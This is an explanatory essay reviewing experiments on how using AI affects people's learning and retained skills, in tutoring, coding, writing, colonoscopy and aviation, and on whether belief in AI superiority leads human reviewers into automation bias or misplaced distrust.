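Steering learners from answers towards hints or explanations usually helps, but the gain is often small. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the benefit of steering students towards hints in the Turkish experiment at 0.18 standard deviations. They found five other experiments that steered some learners towards explanations while everyone used the same tool. Three raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fourth, learners gained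 no more from a scaffolded tutor than from ChatGPT, and in the fifth, written advice reduced the pasting of questions but did not raise exam scores.

Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that handle several jobs at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year but did not know Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

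The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on debugging, or working out why a program fails. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so this quiz result runs against its commercial interest. Using AI saved about two minutes on average, which could be chance. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the group without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand it.

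Reliably detecting a difference of 0.74 takes about 29 people per group, by the rule of thumb 16 / *d*². The study had slightly fewer, so 17 points may overstate the typical loss. Shen and Tamkin also identified six ways of working with the assistant, three of which kept people thinking and preserved their learning. For example, programmers who asked it to explain its code did better than those who handed the task over. But only about half of the 52 participants had AI, so each pattern is based on a handful of people.

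### When less effort taught more

In a survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes them learn less (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Coach not crutch*). The paper's experiments supported the belief about laziness but contradicted the one about learning.

In the main experiment, 2,238 people revised a badly written cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. One group practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the principles. A second group practised without AI, and a third did not practise. Everyone then revised a new letter alone.

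The people who practised with AI pressed about a quarter as many keys as those who practised alone, spent slightly less time and said they had tried less hard. But they then wrote better letters without AI than the other group, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later, when 87% of participants came back for another test.

People who practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who had not practised at all. Rewriting one letter without feedback apparently taught them nothing, so AI had little useful practice to displace. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter that AI had revised, and did no more practice, improved as much as those who used the tool. This suggests that the tool helped by giving people a good example of how to apply principles they had only read about.

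Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and wrote personal feedback on each letter. People who practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who received the editors' advice. However, this score measured how well a letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When other raters chose which applicant they would rather interview, letters from the two groups did equally well. On this measure, people who practised with AI in the main experiment also had only a modest advantage over those who practised alone, at 54% to 50%. A cover letter is short and follows a formula, so one good example may teach a large part of the skill, but it would teach much less of a skill like literary translation.

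Contractor and Reyes found a gain from AI use with a harder task. In a supervised room, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

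Here too, the benefit seems to have depended on what students asked for. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work. The essays that AI largely wrote scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later the same students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group. Both results come from only about seven students.

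These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues partly because the participants had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes paid students more for doing well, while Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee. Someone who earns the same either way has little reason to turn down a ready-made answer. The students also had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so they gained little by rushing, whereas people doing fractions online could leave when they finished. Homework is often more like the online fractions task than the supervised sessions. Strömberg and colleagues found that, among Chinese secondary students who used AI, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had the same exam scores.

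Expertise may also matter. In an experiment by David Autor and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes describe, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the history of Go, where professionals learned much from programs. But in the cover-letter experiment, initially weak writers gained as much from AI as strong ones.

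### Endoscopists in Poland, Japan and Norway

The participants in these experiments were mostly learning something new or practising a school skill for a few minutes. The best evidence on whether professionals lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

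Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software for spotting growths. The software arrived in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

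Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true loss could be slight or very large. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, has several objections:

- The researchers did not say clearly whether chance had assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI.
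- They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a hurried inspection finds less.
- There were too few examinations, about 34 per doctor in the second period, to see whether each doctor had got worse.

The share of patients who were women also fell, from 62% before the software arrived to 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it. After the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Unrecorded differences may explain some of this gap. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any adenomas that doctors newly missed were probably less dangerous ones.

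Doctors might also have moved their attention elsewhere, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor whose software reliably marks growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals let doctors' own vigilance lapse, and they recommend regular practice with the software off. In a reply printed with their letter, Budzyń and two colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

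A longer study in Japan was more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it put AI software in half of its exam rooms. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived kept improving, and the weaker ones stayed at the same level.

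The good doctors might have improved anyway over three years of experience, and the study had no comparison group that worked entirely without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered one centre, left out novices and was co-written by developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, made a different objection. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference. They think unrecorded differences between the patients are a likelier explanation.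 The dispute leaves the question of deskilling open, but it shows that a steady adenoma detection rate does not settle whether patients are safer.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, compared the performance of 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases, and the researchers measured the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

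| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found growths more often while the software was on. Once it was removed, their results, adjusted for the kinds of patient they saw, did not differ detectably from those at the start. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often in the last phase than in the first, five more often, and two about as often.

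For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. It excludes a fall as large as the 31% in Poland, although the two teams, which both included Yuichi Mori, measured different outcomes. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using the software.

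Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients and states that the priority question for research is how using AI during training affects later unaided performance.

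### A simple model of practice and forgetting

A small model shows why experts and beginners might fare so differently. Let skill *S* run from 0 to 100, and let *u* be the share of the work that a person does unaided. In each period, say a month, skill changes by

change in S = −0.02S + 0.08u(100 − S)

The first term is forgetting, which removes 2% of a person's skill each month. The second is learning from unaided practice, which slows as skill approaches 100. Skill stops changing when the two terms cancel out, at

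S = 8u / (0.02 + 0.08u)

Someone who does all their work unaided settles at 8 / 0.10 = 80, while someone who does a quarter of it unaided settles at 2 / 0.04 = 50. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has estimated them. The table shows where people would stand after ten months.

| Starting point | All work unaided | A quarter of work unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, skill 80 | 80 | 70 |
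| Beginner, skill 0 | 52 | 17 |

The expert loses 10 points, while the beginner ends up 35 points behind where they could have been. The beginner's loss is also harder to notice because their skill is still rising.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, April 2026) presents a fuller model, in which a person's long-run skill equals their potential multiplied by the share of work they do without AI. Someone who does a quarter of their work unaided therefore keeps a quarter of their potential. In the illustrative model, the same person keeps 50 of a possible 80 points. The results differ because Caosun and Aral assume that people forget only when they hand work to AI, but then forget as fast as they would otherwise learn. In the illustrative model, forgetting is slow and constant, and a little practice largely makes up for it. If the illustrative model is closer to the truth, occasional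 work without AI would preserve most of an expert's skill.

Caosun and Aral also estimate that, at the learning rate they use for most of their examples, a person who returns to unaided work regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. Experiments have not run nearly that long. In one of the longer ones, which they cite, students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less than other students 45 days later.

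Their model also lets AI use depend on skill. If a tool helps weak workers much more than strong ones, weak workers use it more, learn less and become more dependent on it. In one numerical example, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while those who start higher reach their full potential. A manager who cares only about this year's output can move a worker from the second group to the first by requiring more AI use. Workers may also knowingly accept some loss of skill, because the extra output comes immediately and the decline comes later.

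Both models treat work done with AI as if it taught nothing, which the cover-letter and essay experiments contradict. The illustrative model can allow for this with a second quantity, *h*, the amount that an hour of work with AI teaches compared with an hour of unaided work:

change in S = −0.02S + 0.08[u + h(1 − u)](100 − S)

The value of *h* may be close to 0 for someone who copies answers and 0.5 or more for someone who asks for hints. It was evidently above 1 for the people learning to write cover letters. A person who does half their work unaided settles at 67 if *h* is 0 and at 75 if it is 0.5.

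### From a headline to a habit

A superiority claim could reduce skill by lowering *u* or by lowering *h*. Suppose Marta translates half of her texts herself and studies the machine's version of the rest, asking why each phrase is there. With *h* at 0.5, her skill settles at 75. Then she reads that AI translates better than professionals. If she starts translating only a quarter of her texts herself, her skill settles at 71. If she still translates half but copies the machine's version of the rest without studying it, *h* falls to 0 and her skill settles at 67. If she does both, it settles at 50.

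One more headline would probably change few habits, since labels and warnings have had little effect on people in experiments. If it lowered Marta's unaided share from 50% to 48%, her long-run skill would fall by about a quarter of a point. In Caosun and Aral's model, though, the same small drop could tip a beginner who is close to the line from learning into dependence.

One experiment shows that a message can change how people use AI and what they learn as a result. *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Laura Schmidt, Niklas Obergassel and Julian Roelle had 104 university students spend 20 minutes learning four ideas from social psychology with ChatGPT. Some read that the session would be a success if they felt they had learned a lot. The rest read that they should gain more and better knowledge than the other participants.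 Everyone put the instructions into their own words before starting, and the researchers repeated the goal every five minutes.

The competitive group asked the chatbot for details that sound impressive, such as who coined a term and in what year. The group aiming to learn asked for ways to remember the material, and explained the ideas better on the test afterwards. The competitive students reported more pressure and anxiety. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they applied the ideas to new situations or in how much they enjoyed the session.

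The two groups had the same tool and the same amount of time, so the instructions caused the difference in what they learned. It is less certain that the change in prompts was the reason, because students told to compete may also have read the answers less carefully or worried more during the test. The instructions gave students a goal but no information about how good AI is. They were also far more forceful than a headline, because students had to paraphrase them and were reminded of them every five minutes. Still, telling students to outdo each other is fairly close to telling them that they must keep up with a machine.

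Students may also rely on AI because they expect too much of it. At the end of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by about 25 points. Students in the AI group guessed 3, and the actual gain a week later was about 4. Trying the tool seems to have corrected an inflated belief. Public claims may have helped create that belief, but the researchers did not ask where it came from.

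No published study appears to measure the whole path from hearing a claim about AI, to using AI differently, to losing unaided skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses data that could capture the later steps. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site where nobody prevents the use of AI, and checked who later qualified for contests that forbid it. The patterns are consistent with the contests admitting people who add AI to their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. But Yao did not vary what the programmers heard about AI.

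The proposed experiment with language beginners could cover the first step as well if researchers let the students use a chatbot between supervised sessions and recorded what they asked it. They could also check whether the students who relied on the chatbot most became worse at spotting its mistakes.

The effect may be too small to detect easily. Suppose a claim raised the share of students who ask mainly for answers from 61% to 66%, and that asking for answers instead of hints causes a loss of 0.30 standard deviations, as the second fraction trial suggests. The average loss would be 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 standard deviations, and by the same rule of thumb researchers would need about 71,000 students in each group to detect it reliably. A study of realistic size would need much stronger or more frequent messages, or would have to test each step separately.

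## Does belief in AI superiority weaken human oversight?

Suppose Marta reviews machine-translated contracts for a translation agency. To catch a mistake, she must decide to check a passage and then recognise the error. A claim that AI translates better than professionals could persuade her that checking is a waste of time, and if it had led her to practise less as a student, she would also be worse at recognising errors.

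### When checking pays

A reviewer who weighs only costs and benefits should check a piece of work when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose a missed mistake costs €100, and checking a passage takes €2 of Marta's time. The table shows what a check is worth on average.

| Error rate she believes | Chance that she catches an error | Value of a check | Worth €2? |
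|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | €4.00 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.8 | €2.40 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.5 | €1.50 | No |
| 1% | 0.8 | €0.80 | No |

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors should check whenever she thinks the error rate is above 2.5%, while one who catches half should check only when she thinks it is above 4%. Losing skill therefore makes reviewers check less often as well as less accurately, because they have less reason to look for errors they would probably miss.

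A headline that leads Marta to stop checking saves her time if the machine errs in 1% of passages, but if it errs in 5%, she loses €2 on average for each passage she leaves unchecked. The claim "better than professionals" does not specify an error rate. It would be true of a machine that errs in 5% of passages if professionals erred in 8%, so Marta could believe it and still have good reason to check.

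Checking is also less worthwhile for someone who bears only part of the loss. If Marta would lose only €20 of the €100, checking is worthwhile for her only above an error rate of 12.5%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often and answered more accurately.

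The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The researchers varied the effort but not the participants' attitudes, so the evidence that a good opinion of AI causes careless review is weaker.

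### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The term comes from aviation research, according to Sánchez. The bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to act on wrong advice. Researchers use a related term, complacency, for when people watch a system less closely as they come to trust it.

Wrong advice from an AI can make even experienced people much less accurate. Sánchez cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

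Other studies find smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Online experiments may therefore exaggerate how carelessly professionals review AI, although professionals also showed automation bias in the mammogram study.

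*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some participants who highly trusted chatbots accepted their answers without checking them, even though they had fact-checking tools available. Some used the chatbot itself to check its answers.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a good AI makes its users careless. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

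Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work alone or with an AI that was nearly perfect, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time. Recruiters with the 85% system read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% system read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters then practised with their AI on eight applications and learned after each one whether they had been right.

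| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. That difference is clear, but the difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a ten-point score that counted both correctness and their confidence in each decision (7.4 compared with 7.2), but that result is only borderline statistically significant.

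The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the 75.4% accuracy. If the 53% is simply how often recruiters agreed with the weaker AI, they must have overruled about 24 of its 25 errors per hundred applications to be that accurate. People who got 72.3% right on their own are unlikely to have done that.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters who used it got 74.4% right, so for every hundred applications they changed about 11 more recommendations from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On this reading, the recruiters overrode the AI too often. Collins also notes that the two descriptions differed in several words besides the percentage, so the experiment cannot be used to tell which difference mattered. The systems also differed in quality, and recruiters had tried them out, so the extra effort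 may have come from seeing more mistakes rather than from reading about them.

Dell'Acqua's explanation resembles the checking calculation. In a formal model, a person makes an effort only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to justify it, which happens less often when the AI is more precise. The model implies that underrating the AI never makes decisions worse, but only because it assumes that anyone who makes an effort gets the answer right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a reviewer who works hard can still err and turn a good recommendation into a bad decision.

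### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

To isolate the effect of what reviewers are told about an AI, researchers have to change the description and keep the AI the same. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to play doctors and classify 60 tissue images by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each image and was wrong on the same ten for everyone, those with a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. Some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The students then classified 25 more images without the AI.

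In two later experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the researchers replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment included people who never had help from AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was removed |
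|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students caught 87% of the AI's errors when they had read about its failures, 80% when they had read about its successes and 71% when they had read neither. Only the difference between the 87% and 71% groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI phase. What students had read did not affect their performance when the AI was right.

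The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made no detectable difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people without AI, on a task that almost anyone can do alone. Vicente and Matute cite Kim and Song's finding that people accepted fewer recommendations when told how accurate an AI was. It made no difference whether the figure was given as "20% error" or "80% accuracy".

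The students' estimates of the AI's error rate count against the simple checking calculation. After the task, students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI had erred 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its mistakes most often. Those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Perhaps a sentence about errors works by directing people's attention to the image in front of them, whatever it does to their estimate of the overall error rate.

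These descriptions concerned one system and came just before the task. A public claim is vaguer, and people may hear it months earlier. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of experiments, found that clinicians with negative views of AI agreed with it less often, but that no study had tested whether such prior attitudes affected performance. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. It raises the possibility that they would trust the AI more if they heard it had been validated, but its experiments did not test this.

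### The cost of too much doubt

Claims of superiority do not make people accept everything an AI produces, since reviewers often reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Cadets were warier of bad advice than the public, but no more willing to accept good advice.

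Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. A fictitious lie detector also judged each account. It was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate, barely better than chance, for others. Participants followed the more accurate one more closely, so information about accuracy did affect how much they relied on it, but not enough.

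The researchers measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The poor system scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 after adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance. People especially resisted confident accusations of lying. Those who thought they were better than the AI departed from its verdicts the most, although decades of research show that untrained people detect lies little better than they would by guessing.

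*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that the same participants put in less effort and relied too little on the AI. In 2024 the researchers paid 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements were true, with a link to a Google search. Each statement appeared next to a probability that it was true, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and calibrated so that about 90% of the statements marked 90% were true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

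Yet participants still overruled the AI too often. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. When it put the probability at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leaving the rest to people. In a second experiment, this raised accuracy to 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help and 68.9% when they did so without it.

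Participants overruled the AI mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Statements they reported as certainly false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas making people give the AI's information its proper weight would have added only 0.1. They note that radiologists in an earlier study, by contrast, judged their own ability about right but distrusted the AI.

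A true superiority claim could therefore help an overconfident reviewer, by lowering their opinion of their own ability, while making another reviewer lazy. It may not even raise trust in the AI, since people who imagined losing to one at poker trusted it less. A reviewer needs an accurate estimate of how often the system fails on the kind of case being reviewed. Learning that the machine errs on 1% of delivery dates and 8% of liability clauses would help Marta more than being told whether it beats professionals.

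### Overseeing a machine that is better than you

A chess spectator could not have improved Deep Blue's moves, but oversight does not always require matching the machine. A reviewer can help as long as some of the machine's errors are visible to them and they leave most of its correct work alone. For yes-or-no decisions, where overruling a wrong answer produces the right one, a reviewer improves the result when

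errors rescued > correct answers spoiled

Suppose an AI gets 25 of 100 cases wrong and a human reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer corrects 15 cases, so they improve the overall result if they wrongly overrule fewer than 15 of the 75 correct answers, or 20%. If a better AI gets only 5 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects 3 and must wrongly overrule fewer than 3 of the 95 correct answers, or about 3%. As AI improves, reviewers have to become much more selective about when they intervene, even if they still catch the same share of errors.

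Agarwal and colleagues used their data on how people respond to AI to estimate how accurate fact-checking would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Consulting people on the 13.9% of cases where it would be worthwhile would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so real errors may be rarer. The estimates assume that people respond to Sol as others did to GPT-4o, and the participants were members of the public, not professional fact-checkers.

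Relevant skill helps people resist bad advice from AI, but only partly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged teaching decisions with an AI's labels shown beside them. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%.

How the AI's work is presented may affect oversight as much as belief in its superiority does. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. People who answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same over-reliance.

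*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar benefit from withholding the verdict in fact-checking. When people saw only the evidence that an AI had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on statements the AI judged correctly, and did not fall on statements it misjudged (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). People who are less accurate than the AI can still evaluate its evidence, but a verdict alone leaves them to decide whether to trust it.

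Spotting some errors also takes less skill than doing the work. Someone who noticed that 22% of the answers in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment were blank could have questioned its conclusion without being able to design a better experiment, though they would have needed to know what a normal result looks like.

Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out similar requirements for heart ultrasound in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, written on behalf of the British Society of Echocardiography. They want clinicians to learn data literacy, quality assurance and how to interpret AI models, and to keep the final decision. They also warn that people with little training can take usable images with AI guidance but may not recognise a poor view or a serious abnormality. Such an operator could appear to supervise the software without being able to tell when it was wrong.

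### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them. In Vicente and Matute's summary, the person in charge must be able to understand the system's strengths and limits, interpret its output and override it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act, passed in 2024, originally set these duties to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

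Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. Vicente and Matute tested a general warning, similar to what the Act requires, in two experiments, and it failed to reduce errors during AI use in one of them. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Vicente and Matute also note that current law does not define adequate supervision or specify which skills overseers need. The awareness requirement alone would not stop a company from appointing a reviewer who understands automation bias but lacks the skills to check the AI's work.

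In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, because it feared that constant use of autopilots was eroding their flying skills. The recommendation was not binding, so airlines could differ in how much practice they offered.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the plane was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept these mental skills better. Hand-flying practice may therefore protect the skills least at risk, while the ability to notice a failure may depend more on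 staying engaged when the autopilot is on. But the study was too small to show how much practice is enough, and it did not randomly assign pilots to years with and without practice.

The same idea could apply to desk work. The endoscopists' results and the simple model of practice and forgetting suggest that experts could keep much of a skill by regularly working unaided. Marta's agency could have her translate one contract a week from scratch, which would maintain her ability to recognise a bad clause but would not give her a reason to look for one.

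To keep Marta checking the machine's work, the agency could plant errors in it, just as airport software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert. If the machine errs in 1% of passages and the agency alters another 3%, about one passage in 25 will contain an error. As long as missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one, each check is worth €3.20 to her, so she has a reason to keep looking however good she believes the machine is.
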